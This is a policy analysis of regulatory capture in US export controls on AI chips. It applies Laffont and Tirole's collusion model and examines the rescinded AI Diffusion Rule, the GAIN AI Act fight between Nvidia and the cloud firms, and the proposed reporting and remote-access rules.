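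The agency that investigates for Congress cannot forge evidence. But because searches sometimes fail, it can hide evidence it has found and report that it found none.

Suppose the agency discovers that the technology is cheap. If the agency tells Congress, the company loses R, so the company will spend up to R to keep the agency quiet. If the technology is expensive, the company has nothing to hide and offers nothing. The company seldom pays in cash. Laffont and Tirole list future jobs, personal friendships, a company's willingness not to criticize the agency in public, and help for elected officials who have influence over the agency. These favors are wasteful and sometimes risky, so a benefit worth $1 to an official costs the company more than $1, say 1 + λ dollars. Officials can therefore gain at most R / (1 + λ) by keeping quiet.

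To match that, Congress must reward the agency by at least R / (1 + λ) for reporting the truth. If R is $100 million and λ is 1, the reward has to be $50 million. Because this is expensive, Congress also moves the company's contract closer to simple reimbursement of costs, so that the company gains less by lying about them. If that lowers R to $40 million, a reward of $20 million is enough. But a company whose costs are reimbursed has less reason to cut them. The change also reduces the agency's discretion, in the sense that less depends on what the agency reports.

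If Congress gets this right, nobody pays a bribe, but the public still pays for the rewards and for a less efficient contract. An investigator who looked only for improper payments would find none and might conclude that capture was not a problem.

The model also explains why some interests have more influence than others. An agency can offer only to conceal information, so a group that wants Congress to know the truth gains nothing by paying it. This gives a company that benefits from ignorance an advantage over a public that would benefit from disclosure, even if the two care equally about the result. But Congress responds to the risk of collusion by reducing R, so a company with the low-cost technology earns a smaller rent than it would if it couldn't influence the agency at all.

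For BIS, the valuable secret might be how easily engineers could restore the speed of a chip that its designer had slowed down for China, or how many of a distributor's chips have gone missing. Congress can't offer civil servants $50 million to reveal such facts, but it can reduce their discretion by writing limits into law. BIS instead increased its discretion in January 2026, when it moved the H200 from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review. Each sale now depends more on officials' judgment, so companies have more reason to try to influence them.

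The model has two limitations. It assumes a Congress that wants only the public good, which Laffont and Tirole call an oversimplification. Their companion paper, *The Politics of Government Decision Making* (1989), examines how restricting regulators' powers changes their incentive to side with an interest group. The model also has only one firm (or one united industry), so it can't directly show that an agency facing three firms is safer than one facing a single firm. There are still reasons to think so. A single firm needs no time or money to organize, which keeps λ low. An agency with several firms can also check one firm's story against another's. For example, AMD's engineers could tell BIS a good deal about whether Nvidia's account of a chip is plausible.

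### Threats against a company the country needs

In the main version of their model, Laffont and Tirole assume that the government can't do without the company's product. They also consider a version in which Congress can refuse to buy from any company that claims to have the expensive technology. Lying then gains a company nothing, so R falls to zero and the agency no longer has a secret worth selling. But Congress gets no product when the expensive technology is the only one available. A company's hold over the government therefore depends heavily on how much the government needs its product.

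The threat of a severe penalty is also a weak deterrent when imposing it would do the country more harm than good. Suppose a chip designer ignores signs that one of its distributors is smuggling, and this does $1 billion of harm to national security. BIS could bar the company from exporting altogether, but that would prevent only another $1 billion of harm and cost the country $5 billion in lost sales and taxes. Officials who consider only this case will choose a milder penalty. The company can predict this, so the threat gives it little reason to be more careful.

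An agency can escape this trap by building a reputation for carrying out its threats even when doing so does damage. Laffont and Tirole say in a footnote that an agency's threat to hurt consumers by hiding what it knows is similarly empty unless the agency can build a reputation for toughness. Such a reputation is harder to build when there are few firms. An agency that supervises 300 exporters can punish one as a warning to the rest and barely affect supply, but an agency that supervises two chip designers would have to punish half the firms it oversees.

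BIS can still act against these firms. A fine takes money from a company without stopping its production. Refusing a license, the ordinary tool of export control, doesn't deprive the United States of chips either, and may leave more of them for American buyers. This puts BIS in a stronger position than a regulator whose only serious threat is to close the sole local power station. BIS loses that advantage if the government comes to want the exports. At a 15 percent share of the proceeds, refusing $10 billion of sales to China would cost the government $1.5 billion.

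### Customers, rivals and publicity

So far nobody has lobbied against the company, but the businesses that buy its chips can have lobbyists too. A steel tariff, for example, helps steelmakers but hurts carmakers, who therefore have reason to oppose it. *Lobbying Competition Over Trade Policy* used data from more than 40 countries to test whether such opposition matters. Other industries buy around half of manufacturing output, and the results fitted a model in which lobbying by both buyers and producers influences trade policy.

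Nvidia's largest customers are some of the richest companies in the world, so by Olson's reasoning Microsoft or Amazon might well find it worthwhile to pay for a campaign alone. American buyers may also gain when BIS keeps chips in the country, so their interests conflict with Nvidia's on some rules. But a customer waiting for next year's chips has a reason not to criticize Nvidia publicly, because Nvidia decides who gets them. AMD is a less reliable opponent because it also benefits from a loose limit on chip speed. Huawei gains when BIS refuses Nvidia a license, but as a blacklisted Chinese company it has no influence in Washington.

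Groups with opposed interests can still both want the government to know less. Laffont and Tirole give the example of a polluting company and the people who live near it. The company wants Congress to know little about its costs, so that it can keep its information rent. The neighbors want the same because, in the model, a badly informed Congress orders less production, which means less pollution. Congress therefore has to guard against both groups trying to keep the agency quiet. Similarly, a chip designer and a foreign cloud firm may bargain hard over price and still both prefer that BIS not learn who the final customer is.

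Publicity is another check on capture. Voters have little reason to study chip licensing, however many firms it covers, but reporters would uncover a favor to Nvidia much sooner than one to a hundred obscure exporters. Members of Congress can also win attention by questioning a famous executive. Fame can help the company too. Officials rarely defer to the head of a freight company, but they may defer to a celebrated executive in the way some of Wei and colleagues' interviewees described.

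### What each account predicts for compute rules

If Sastry and colleagues are right about concentration, BIS should know the most about the chip designers and the largest cloud firms. It should know the least about the distributors, small data centers and shell companies further down the chain, which are numerous and change often, and most smuggling should happen among them. If large numbers of chips were diverted for years through the ordinary sales of a firm bound by the rules, and BIS didn't notice, that would be strong evidence against their claim.

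Olson's theory predicts that Nvidia will spend money fighting rules that fall mainly on it, that AMD will spend far less and share the benefit, and that start-ups renting chips will barely appear in the lobbying records. *Law Proofing the Future* concludes more broadly from the same theory that laws written for a particular technology will tend to favor established companies. For chips, that would mean exemptions for large American firms, but it would not explain controls that cost those firms billions of dollars in sales. If Nvidia repeatedly lost to opponents who were many, small and poorly organized, that would be evidence against Olson's theory.

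Bombardini and Trebbi's results suggest that companies would lobby together against a rule that affects the whole industry, for instance through the Semiconductor Industry Association, the main US chip trade association. Nvidia would probably lobby alone over whether one of its own chips falls above or below a limit. This second prediction deserves less confidence because it rests more on reasoning about licenses than on their tariff data.

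Laffont and Tirole's model suggests that there will be fights over information. Under the model, we would expect firms bound by the rules to resist reporting where their chips are and who uses them, even where complying would cost little, and to prefer case-by-case decisions to fixed limits. We would also expect members of Congress who distrust the agency to try to write the limits into law themselves. The model would not easily explain a company volunteering damaging facts about its own sales, unless the company expected BIS to find out anyway.

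Because of the problem of threats, BIS can be expected to penalize small traders and middlemen severely, but to negotiate settlements with the chip designers and accept their promises to do better. It can also be expected to refuse export licenses more readily when the government has no stake in the sale. One severe penalty against Nvidia would be stronger evidence against this prediction than many against smugglers.

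Several of these predictions could be true together, because a short list of firms can make rules easier both to enforce and to weaken. They conflict most directly over where BIS gets its facts. Having few firms to watch is an advantage if BIS learns about a company's chips mainly from outside sources, such as satellite images, customs records and a rival's engineers. But if only Nvidia's employees can say where its chips have gone, having few firms is a disadvantage because BIS has nobody else to ask.

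## Did industry lobbying end the AI Diffusion Rule?

The AI Diffusion Rule was the broadest of the AI compute rules, and BIS abandoned it two days before companies had to comply. Nvidia had attacked the rule from the day it came out, and BIS's reasons for dropping it resembled the industry's objections. That makes the decision an obvious candidate for regulatory capture, though several governments and a newly elected president also disliked the rule.

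### What the rule would have done

Until 2025, American companies could ship AI chips to most countries without a license. In January 2025, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued a rule requiring a license to send advanced chips anywhere in the world, with some exceptions. Its main reasons were that Chinese companies had been buying chips through subsidiaries in countries the controls did not cover, and that it wanted the huge clusters that train the most advanced models to be located where theft and diversion were unlikely.

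The United States and 18 allies, including Japan, Taiwan, South Korea, Britain, Germany and France, formed the most favored group. Companies headquartered in these countries could still receive chips there without a license if they certified that they would not pass the chips to outsiders or rent outsiders enough computing power to train a frontier model. BIS kept its strict rules unchanged for China, Macau and other countries under a US arms embargo. All other countries formed a middle group, including India, Switzerland, Singapore, the Gulf states and 17 of the European Union's 27 members.

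BIS capped each middle-group country at 790 million TPP, its measure of chip performance, from 2025 through 2027. That equals about 50,000 H100s. BIS would normally approve license applications until a country reached its cap, and refuse them afterward. A country could get a cap up to twice as high if its government gave the US government security promises it found satisfactory.

Small orders did not count toward the cap. A buyer could receive up to 26.9 million TPP a year, or about 1,700 H100s, without a license if the chips came directly from the exporter rather than through a distributor.

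Data center operators could also get around the cap by becoming "validated end users", companies that BIS has vetted and that can then receive chips without a license for each shipment. There were two versions:

- A universal authorization let a company from the United States or an allied country build data centers almost anywhere. It could put no more than 25 percent of its AI computing power outside the allied group, and no more than 7 percent in any one country there. American companies also had to keep at least half in the United States.
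- A national authorization was open to operators from any country outside the embargoed group. The limit for each company in each country rose from 633 million TPP (about 40,000 H100s) in early 2025 to 5.06 billion (about 320,000) in 2027. BIS chose these figures to keep such clusters roughly a year behind the ones it expected the most advanced models to need.

Poland was a middle-group country. Ordinary Polish buyers could have bought 50,000 H100s under license by the end of 2027, or 100,000 if the Polish government had given the security promises. Ten universities and companies that each used the full small-order exemption every year could have bought another 51,000. Each Polish operator with a national authorization could have reached 320,000. An American cloud firm that owned the equivalent of 2 million H100s could have installed 140,000 of them in Poland under a universal authorization.

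The cap was therefore much looser than it looked, but mainly for companies that BIS had approved. It was also large enough to matter for training, because 50,000 H100s in one place could finish a run of 10^26 operations in about two months. Newer chips would have used up the cap faster. Nvidia's B200 has a TPP of about 36,000, so the cap covers only about 22,000 of them.

The rule also covered model weights, the learned numbers that make a model work. BIS required companies to get a license to export the weights of a model trained with 10^26 operations or more, unless anyone could download those weights.

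### Which firms stood to gain or lose

| Provision | Firms it favored | Firms it hurt |
|---|---|---|
| Caps on middle-group countries | Cloud firms from allied countries, which would face fewer foreign rivals | Nvidia, AMD and server makers; local cloud firms without BIS approval |
| Small-order exemption | Small companies and universities | Distributors |
| Universal authorization | Amazon, Google and Microsoft | Cloud firms with less computing power at home and large plans abroad |
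| National authorization | Large local operators able to meet US security terms | Small local operators |
| Licenses for unpublished model weights | Developers that published their weights, such as Meta | OpenAI, Anthropic and Google |

Critics argued that the universal authorization would entrench the largest American cloud firms. Percentage limits do favor larger firms. A cloud firm with 100,000 H100s could have put only 7,000 in Poland, while the firm with 2 million could have put 140,000 there. A universal authorization also covered many countries with one approval, while a local operator expanding across borders had to qualify in each country separately.

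The charge is only partly right. German and Japanese companies could apply for the universal authorization on easier terms than American companies, the only ones required to keep half their computing power at home. A smaller firm could apply for a national authorization instead, and by 2027 its limit in Poland would have been more than double the American giant's. The giants' advantage was mostly speed and less paperwork, which still matters a lot to a company trying to sign up customers quickly.

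Nvidia had the most to lose. It had been courting governments that wanted their own AI data centers, and these were the buyers the caps restricted. Any demand that moved from those governments to Google or Amazon would have gone to companies that design some of their own chips.

### Who asked for what

Oracle attacked the rule first, on January 5, 2025, before BIS had released it. Ken Glueck, an executive vice president, predicted on the company's blog that it would be among the most destructive ever to hit the American technology industry, and that Chinese companies would take the markets it closed. Three months earlier, Oracle had announced plans to invest more than $6.5 billion in Malaysia, another middle-group country.

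Nvidia published its statement on January 13, the day the rule came out. Ned Finkle, its head of government affairs, called the rule misguided, complained that officials had drafted it in secret, and said it would weaken American competitiveness without improving security. He also praised the first Trump administration's approach to AI. The second Trump administration was due to begin a week later, so he was presumably writing for incoming officials as much as for outgoing ones.

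The Semiconductor Industry Association objected mainly to the process. Its president, John Neuffer, said the government had rushed out a major change days before a presidential transition and without meaningful input from industry. BIS's account of the drafting gives him some support, because it mentions the Departments of Defense, Energy and State, the intelligence agencies and unnamed technical experts, but no consultation with companies. BIS did invite public comments, with a deadline of May 15, the day companies had to start complying.

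Microsoft's criticism was milder. Its president, Brad Smith, said in January that the company was confident it could meet the rule's security standards. On February 27 he asked the Trump administration to keep the security requirements but remove the quantity limits on middle-group countries, arguing that countries unsure of their supply of American chips would turn to China. These changes would have made the rule close to ideal for Microsoft, which could afford the security requirements and wanted to sell everywhere.

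Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, was the most prominent company to support the rule. On April 30 it urged the administration to keep the rule and lower its small-order limit, so that smugglers could not combine many orders of just under 1,700 chips. It also asked for more enforcement funding and an easier way for countries that signed security agreements to get higher caps. As evidence of smuggling, it cited chips hidden in a fake pregnancy bump and others packed with live lobsters. Nvidia dismissed these as tall tales, and a spokesperson added that "America cannot manipulate regulators to capture victory in AI."

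So Nvidia was in effect accusing Anthropic of seeking the kind of capture Stigler described, a rule that holds back rivals. Both companies had a stake in the outcome. Anthropic does not sell chips, it would have had fewer foreign competitors under the caps, and two of its largest investors, Amazon and Google, were among the firms best placed to win universal authorizations. But it would also have had to comply with the controls on model weights.

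The trade association spoke for the firms on the AI Diffusion Rule, but Nvidia, Oracle and Microsoft also campaigned separately and didn't all want the same thing. Bombardini and Trebbi's findings on trade lobbying suggested that firms would fight a rule like this together. But a rule with so many exceptions affects each company differently, even when none can get a private deal.

### How BIS dropped it

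In mid-April seven Republican senators asked Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick to withdraw the rule, warning that buyers would choose cheap Chinese substitutes. Two weeks later, the press reported that officials were considering replacing the three groups with agreements between governments. They were also considering cutting the small-order exemption from 1,700 H100s to about 500, a change Anthropic favored, according to the same reports. On May 7 the Commerce Department confirmed that it would replace the rule, which it called overly complex and bureaucratic.

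The announcement came on May 13. Kirkland & Ellis' *BIS Rescission of the Biden Administration’s AI Diffusion Framework* (2025) reports that Under Secretary Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS, had told enforcement officials not to enforce the rule. BIS said the rule "would have stifled American innovation" and had damaged relations with dozens of countries by giving them second-tier status. Kharon, a sanctions and trade risk research company, observed that these reasons matched the industry's criticisms and named Nvidia as the most notable critic.

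The same day, BIS issued three guidance documents warning about using Huawei's AI chips, about letting Chinese companies train models on American chips, and about signs that a buyer might divert a shipment. Morrison Foerster's *AI Diffusion Rule Out but BIS Increases Compliance Obligations for Companies* describes the result as extra checks for exporters and more room to work with countries the rule would have restricted.

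President Trump and Jensen Huang were both in Saudi Arabia that day, the start of Trump's Gulf tour. Nvidia announced a sale of 18,000 of its newest chips to Humain, a Saudi state-backed AI company. Later that week, the press reported a preliminary deal to let the United Arab Emirates import 500,000 advanced Nvidia chips a year, a fifth of them for the local company G42. If the chips were B200s, G42's annual share would have been more than four times the rule's three-year cap for the whole country.

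### Eighteen months without a replacement

BIS had promised a formal notice of rescission and a replacement rule, but neither appeared for a year and a half. In August 2026, CustomsMobile's *Supplement No. 10 to Part 748*, an online copy of the regulations, still contained the conditions for universal and national authorizations.

Companies therefore had a rule on the books that the government had told them to ignore, and the law firm Pillsbury said they had to judge the legal risks for themselves. In November 2025 Senator Elizabeth Warren asked the Comptroller General, who heads Congress's audit office, to decide whether the May press release was a rule. Under the Congressional Review Act, an agency has to send a new rule to Congress before it takes effect, and Congress can vote to reject it. A press release avoids that vote and leaves critics little to challenge in detail.

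The confusion also affected an older rule that, since November 2023, had required exporters to get a license to sell advanced chips to Chinese companies' subsidiaries anywhere in the world. The Diffusion Rule absorbed that duty into its worldwide license requirement. Once BIS stopped enforcing the worldwide requirement, it was unclear whether the older duty still applied. On Sunday, May 31, 2026, BIS issued guidance saying that it did. The law firm Holland & Knight noted that issuing guidance on a Sunday was rare. Crowell & Moring (2026), another law firm, attributes the ambiguity directly to the rollback.

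Whether Chinese companies took advantage of this is disputed. Tech Times' *BIS Closed China AI Chip Loophole* (2026) says they may have bought Nvidia's Blackwell chips without licenses for 18 months, but also cites a Bloomberg report that Trump officials disputed whether any gap had existed. Eighteen months is at the high end because it requires counting from January 2025, when BIS rewrote the license requirement, rather than from May, when BIS announced that it would stop enforcing the rule.

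By then, officials were preparing a reduced version. Tom's Hardware's *New US export controls reportedly target Chinese access to remote AI servers* reported that they might show it to industry as early as September. The remote access rule followed in November 2026 and removed the caps, the authorizations' percentage limits and the controls on model weights from the regulations. *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole* (Dille, 2026) describes the rule as the government's first policy response to the scandal surrounding Huang's resignation. Both accounts may be right, since officials could have spent months drafting the rule and released it when the scandal made further delay awkward.

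The new rule replaces only part of the old one. It requires licenses for data centers that serve Chinese customers and for shipments to Malaysia, Brazil and three other countries. Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, expects much closer scrutiny of sales to data centers that other companies run abroad. But the rule has no worldwide license requirement and no cap for any country, so a Polish university, for example, can buy any number of H100s.

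BIS kept two parts of the Diffusion Rule, according to Morrison Foerster. One is an exception for companies that make or store chips, so that a license isn't needed at every step of the supply chain. The other extends US jurisdiction to foreign-made chips bound for any country. BIS is taking comments on the new rule until January 19, 2027, so its details could still change.

All five newly restricted countries had been in the middle group. The exemption for qualifying American companies in those countries is more generous than the old universal authorization because it has no percentage limits. Microsoft had wanted an end to quantity limits, and American cloud firms now have that.

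### Was the rule worth keeping?

The best argument against the rule was that it treated some allies as security risks. Poland and Portugal are NATO members and share a single market with Germany, but they would have faced caps and Germany would not. The European Commission protested on the day of publication that the EU was an economic opportunity for the United States, not a security risk. The rule was also hard to follow, with three new license exceptions, two kinds of authorization and a limit that changed every quarter. Its fixed numbers would have become outdated quickly because the industry's largest clusters grow several times bigger each year.

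Nvidia, Oracle and Microsoft also argued that capped countries would buy from China. In 2025 that argument was weaker than it sounded, because Huawei had few chips to spare for capped countries such as Poland or Brazil. A month after BIS dropped the rule, Kessler told Congress that Huawei could make no more than 200,000 AI chips that year and would deliver most or all of them inside China. The argument is stronger over a longer period, because a country that expects American limits has a reason to help a Chinese supplier grow.

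Supporters of the rule could argue that it would have helped BIS keep track of where the world's AI chips were and who owned them, because large exports would have required a license application, a certification or a report. The caps also gave Washington bargaining power, since a government could get a higher cap by promising better security. The Trump administration kept bargaining, but case by case, in private deals whose terms are harder for outsiders to compare.

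The strongest evidence that dropping the rule left a gap is that BIS later filled part of it. In November 2026, BIS imposed license requirements on those five countries, citing the risk of diversion it had described in January 2025. A narrower rule could have covered them all along without restricting Portugal.

### How far lobbying explains the result

The companies' requests are well documented and came before the decision. Nvidia, Oracle and the Semiconductor Industry Association opposed the whole rule, while Microsoft wanted one part removed. In May 2025 BIS went further than Microsoft had asked and gave Nvidia nearly everything it wanted on this rule. BIS reversed some of that in November 2026.

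It is much harder to show that the companies caused the change. BIS's complaint about stifled innovation is too common among business lobbies to trace to particular companies. Its complaint about second-tier status is more specific, but Microsoft and the European Commission had both made it, and diplomats could have thought of it themselves. Morrison Foerster mentions protests from industry and allies together as background to the decision.

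Dealings with foreign governments explain the timing of the rule's end well. The president was about to offer chips to Gulf rulers, and a published cap of 50,000 H100s would have been embarrassing. European objections probably mattered less, since the same administration readily quarreled with Europe over tariffs. The rule's complexity was a good reason to simplify it, but officials could have done that by deleting the caps and keeping the reporting requirements.

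The election was probably the largest single cause. The outgoing administration had issued a sweeping rule in its last week, and the new president had campaigned against regulation and preferred to bargain with countries one at a time. His officials were not simply following Nvidia's wishes, since they had considered a stricter limit on small orders and in April had stopped Nvidia's H20 sales to China by requiring a license. They would quite possibly have dropped the caps even without Nvidia's public opposition. Lobbying may still have given them arguments and helped turn a plan to revise the rule into a decision to abandon it.

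Nobody can measure how much computing power Chinese companies gained, and so how much the rule's purpose was harmed, because the rule never operated and there is nothing to compare with. The end of the caps on countries like Poland probably made little difference to China. The months of doubt over Chinese subsidiaries and the continued sale of chips to Southeast Asian data centers without a license are more likely to have made a difference.

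The end of the AI Diffusion Rule is not a proven case of capture by Carpenter and Moss's standard. The long wait for a replacement is more suspicious than the rescission. BIS had said that a new rule was coming, and neither the election nor the allies' complaints required an 18-month wait. Chip sellers benefited from every month of delay, but so far no public evidence shows that they asked for it. An agency busy with trade talks and China licenses could also have been slow without their encouragement.

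## Do cloud firms want the same rules as chip firms?

Nvidia and Microsoft both wanted the AI Diffusion Rule's quantity limits removed, but later in 2025 they disagreed over the GAIN AI Act, a bill that would have made chipmakers serve American buyers before Chinese ones. Microsoft and Amazon, two of Nvidia's largest customers, wanted Congress to pass it, and Nvidia wanted it dropped. The bill is therefore a good test of whether a small group of regulated firms will act together.

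### How the GAIN AI Act would have worked

Senator Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, sponsored the bill with senators as far apart as Tom Cotton and Elizabeth Warren. As introduced on its own in November 2025, U.S. Congress' *GAIN AI Act of 2025* (2025) applied to advanced data center chips bound for China or another arms-embargoed country, or for a company with its headquarters or ultimate parent there. A seller would have had to go through four steps:

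1. Announce publicly that the chips were available, and give American buyers at least 15 business days to ask for them.
2. Give preference to any American who asked for some or all of the chips and took real steps to complete the purchase within another 15 business days.
3. Certify to BIS that it had no backlog of American orders for that chip or a comparable one made in a similar way, that it did not foresee the sale causing a backlog or cutting production for Americans over the next 12 months, and that it was not offering foreigners better terms.
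4. Apply for the license, which BIS would have had to refuse if the certification was missing.

The backlog test would have blocked far more sales than the right to buy first, because few Americans wanted the H20, which Nvidia had slowed down to meet export limits, but many were waiting for its faster Blackwell chips. Suppose Nvidia wanted to sell 10,000 H20s to a Chinese internet company, and an American university asked for 500 of them. The right to buy first would hold back only the university's 500. The backlog test would also block the other 9,500 if an American cloud firm had an overdue order for Blackwells and the two products counted as comparable.

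The size of the bill's effect depended on its definition of a backlog. The bill counted only documented orders that the seller could not fill within standard commercial lead times. If those lead times were already nine months, a company could have nine months of unfilled American orders and no backlog under the bill. BIS would have had 90 days to take public comments and write the detailed rules, which would have given chipmakers a second chance to argue over the definition.

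The bill would have helped small American buyers less than its supporters implied. An earlier draft, *SA 3714* (2025) in the Congressional Record, began with the statement that small businesses, start-ups and universities should be in the best position to use AI. But the November text barred officials from choosing between Americans who wanted the same chips, so sellers would have decided. The bill would have given a start-up priority over Alibaba, but not necessarily over Microsoft.

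### What the cloud firms stood to gain

Amazon joined Microsoft in backing the bill in November 2025, and Anthropic also backed it, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in Business Recorder's *Amazon, Microsoft back effort to restrict Nvidia’s exports to China, WSJ reports* (2025). Meta and Google had taken no position.

The obvious attraction was a better supply of chips. The November text also added an exemption for "trusted United States persons" that was not in the September draft. A company with that status could have shipped chips to its own data centers in any country outside the embargoed group without the usual licenses. It would have had to keep at least half its computing power in the United States, meet security standards, limit ownership from countries of concern to 10 percent and undergo annual checks. Unlike the Diffusion Rule's universal authorization, the exemption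 set no limit on how much computing power a company could put in any one country.

Another clause exempted from the priority rules any chips that a company designs and makes purely for its own use. This exemption would probably have covered many of the processors that Google and Amazon build for their own data centers.

investingLive's *Amazon, Microsoft back bill curbing Nvidia’s China chip exports* (2025), a short item on a market news site, says that the bill's corporate backers favored the licensing exemption. It was in the text a week before the report of Amazon's support, but the order of events does not show that the cloud firms wrote it or asked for it. Senators may have added it to win them over.

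Until then, the AI companies had said little publicly about the bill. Transformer's *What the GAIN AI Act could mean for chip exports*, written while the bill was before the Senate, found no formal public statement on it from any of the leading AI developers. Chris MacKenzie of Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group that supported the bill, suggested they were quiet because a company that annoys Nvidia can end up at "the back of the line" for chips. Some observers thought Anthropic could risk speaking out because it also uses Amazon's and Google's chips. Even the later news of support came from unnamed people familiar with the matter.

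This account explains Google's silence less well, since Google relies mainly on its own processors. It may have had little to gain from priority access to Nvidia's chips.

### Nvidia's case and the replies

Nvidia said that the bill was "trying to solve a problem that does not exist". It argued that the H20s it sold to China did not reduce its ability to supply other products, so American customers were not losing chips to Chinese buyers. It also said that the bill would restrict competition in every industry that uses mainstream computing chips, and compared the bill to the Diffusion Rule, which Nvidia had dismissed as "doomer science fiction".

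Huang gave the bill's supporters some help when he said on an earnings call that everything was sold out and that AI start-ups were scrambling for capacity. Nvidia later said that a shortage of computing power to rent did not prove a shortage of chips to buy. The technology policy analyst Paul Triolo made a similar point, adding that a wait of several months may be normal for orders of advanced GPUs.

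Gregory Allen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, disagreed. He argued that every Nvidia chip TSMC could make since 2022 had several willing buyers, so making a chip for China always meant one fewer for someone else. Brian McGrail of the Center for AI Safety Action Fund said that H20s and Blackwells are made from the same components in the same factories, so Nvidia could make more of one by making fewer of the other. A supporters' letter, Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Letter to Congress Keep the GAIN AI Act in the NDAA* (2025), also argued that sales to China leave American buyers worse off.

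The supporters have the stronger argument over any period long enough for Nvidia to change its orders with TSMC, but Nvidia is right over a few months, when the H20s are already in a warehouse.

Nvidia also attacked its critics' motives, presenting the bill as the work of AI "doomers", people who fear that AI could destroy humanity. Some supporters did come from AI safety groups, but Banks called his proposal an "America First" measure, and Cotton and Warren have very different politics. MacKenzie replied that Nvidia was acting out of self-interest and that its earlier denials of chip smuggling were a reason to doubt it now, but neither side's accusations are evidence about whether chips were scarce.

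Nvidia fought the bill hard, which is a little puzzling given the two sides' claims about chip scarcity. If Americans would buy every chip that TSMC could make, Nvidia would lose few sales by selling to them first. If they already had all the chips they wanted, Nvidia could sign the certificate and ship to China. Either way, the bill looks as if it would cost Nvidia little.

Nvidia had a few plausible reasons to oppose the GAIN AI Act. Chinese buyers help keep prices up and make Nvidia less dependent on a handful of American customers who are designing their own chips. A forecast of supply 12 months ahead is mostly guesswork, and Nvidia would have faced penalties for a misleading one. A Chinese company that might lose its delivery to an American buyer at the last moment would also have more reason to buy from Huawei. Two think tank articles, Brookings' *Why the GAIN AI Act would undermine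 US AI preeminence* and CSIS's *The GAIN AI Act Will Undermine the Global Competitiveness*, also predicted that the bill would weaken American chipmakers in world markets. Allen's own institution, CSIS, had published one of the main critiques of the bill, which suggests that the disagreement was not just between people who profited from chip sales and people who didn't.

### Why Congress left it out

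The Senate passed its version of the annual defense bill, which included the GAIN AI Act, on October 9, 2025. The House version did not include the act, so negotiators from the two chambers had to decide whether to keep it.

David Sacks, the White House official in charge of AI policy, pressed lawmakers to remove the measure. He argued that keeping Chinese companies dependent on American chips mattered more than limiting sales. The Decoder's *Tech giants push for priority chip access through new export restrictions* reports that some officials also doubted the law was needed, because the Commerce Department could already refuse licenses. The department did have that power, but the bill's sponsors wanted to force it to refuse licenses it might prefer to grant.

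Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang met President Trump in Washington on December 3, 2025, and then met Republican members of the Senate Banking Committee behind closed doors. Senator John Kennedy, a committee Republican, skipped the meeting and said he did not consider Huang an objective source on sales to China, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang Visits Republicans as Debate Over AI Chips Race* (2025). Senator Elizabeth Warren complained that Huang was lobbying Republicans in secret and wanted him to testify in public.

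Within days, the negotiators left the bill out. *Nvidia's Lobbying Pays Off in AI Export Fight*, a Bloomberg report reprinted by Transport Topics, calls this a massive lobbying win for Nvidia and a loss for Microsoft and Amazon. It also says the White House had lobbied against the bill. The bill's supporters turned to the SAFE Act, which would have written the existing limits on chip sales to China into law.

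Nvidia said publicly for months that it wanted Congress to drop the GAIN AI Act, and Congress dropped it. This differs from a typical case of corrosive capture because Congress declined to add a new rule rather than weakening an existing one.

Nvidia probably influenced the decision, but its influence is hard to separate from the administration's own views. Huang's visit is weak evidence because the text was nearly final by then. The months of lobbying before it are better evidence, and no large American company had more to lose. But Sacks had argued against the bill and for selling more chips to China in general, and the administration had agreed to a trade truce with China only weeks earlier. The White House might have opposed the bill even without Nvidia. Huang had met the president repeatedly, however, and it is unclear how much he had shaped the administration's views.

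Whether the public lost anything depends on what happened to the chips. The GAIN AI Act's stated purpose was to put American buyers first, and it would also have slowed sales to China. When BIS opened the way to H200 sales in January 2026, it attached a condition about American supply, so part of the Act's purpose survived. But BIS can interpret its own condition generously or remove it, whereas the Act would have required it to refuse. The case for capture is stronger here than with the Diffusion Rule, because Nvidia's request was narrower and no American ally was pressing for the same thing. It still doesn't meet Carpenter and Moss's standard for causation.

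### Rules on the cloud firms themselves

Microsoft and Amazon could support the GAIN AI Act at no cost to themselves because it restricted chip firms' sales, but rules on renting out computing power affect their own customers.

In January 2024 BIS proposed that American cloud firms verify the identity of every foreign customer and make their foreign resellers do the same. The cloud firms would also have had to report foreign customers who were training large AI models that could help with cyberattacks. BIS could have excused a firm from the identity checks if the firm ran a good enough program to prevent abuse.

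Cloud firms have reason to dislike a rule requiring customer checks, because checks slow sales and a customer who objects can go to a foreign competitor that doesn't make any. But the largest firms might gain from the rule, since smaller competitors would spend a larger share of their revenue on compliance. If a checking system costs $20 million a year, that is 0.02 percent of revenue for a cloud firm earning $100 billion and 10 percent for one earning $200 million. Microsoft publicly proposed customer checks for powerful AI services in 2023, before BIS published its draft. A company of that size can support checks in principle and still try to shape the details, such as who qualifies for the exemption.

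The second proposal, in September 2024, would have applied to far fewer companies, at most 15 by BIS's estimate. It would have required quarterly reports from anyone in the United States training a model with more than 10^26 operations, or owning a computing cluster able to do more than 10^20 operations a second (roughly 100,000 H100s). The reports would have covered security measures, ownership of the model weights and the results of safety tests.

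The paperwork would have been trivial for those companies, and the main burden would have been the disclosure. The reports would have been valuable to BIS because each company would have answered the same questions, which makes it easier to notice when one company's answers don't fit with the others'. Sastry and colleagues thought a concentrated industry would make this kind of oversight easy.

BIS had finalized neither proposal when President Trump returned to office in January 2025. On his first day, he revoked the 2023 executive order that was the basis for the reporting proposal and the AI training part of the customer proposal. Its identity checks were based on an older order, which Trump had signed on the last full day of his first term, so BIS could have gone ahead with them.

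By June 2026, Representatives Josh Gottheimer and John Moolenaar had proposed a much gentler approach, the Cloud Security Act. It would let cloud firms voluntarily report suspected misuse to the Commerce Department, according to *US Cloud Bill Targets China AI Loophole* (IANS, 2026). The bill would have had little point if mandatory reporting had been in force. A voluntary system also leaves each firm to decide whether to report a customer that pays it millions of dollars a year.

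### The Remote Access Security Act

The House passed a stronger bill, the Remote Access Security Act, by 369 votes to 22 on January 12, 2026. It would let BIS require licenses for remote use of controlled chips and penalize violations, according to Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act to Limit Adversaries’ Remote Access* (2026). BIS could use the power where access "could pose a serious risk" to national security or foreign policy, as quoted in Baker McKenzie's *US House Passes Remote Access Security Act*.

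The bill creates a power and leaves BIS to decide how to use it. A cloud firm therefore has less reason to fight it in Congress than Nvidia had to fight the GAIN AI Act, because BIS would set the important limits later, in a rule the firm could try to influence. That may help explain the lopsided vote.

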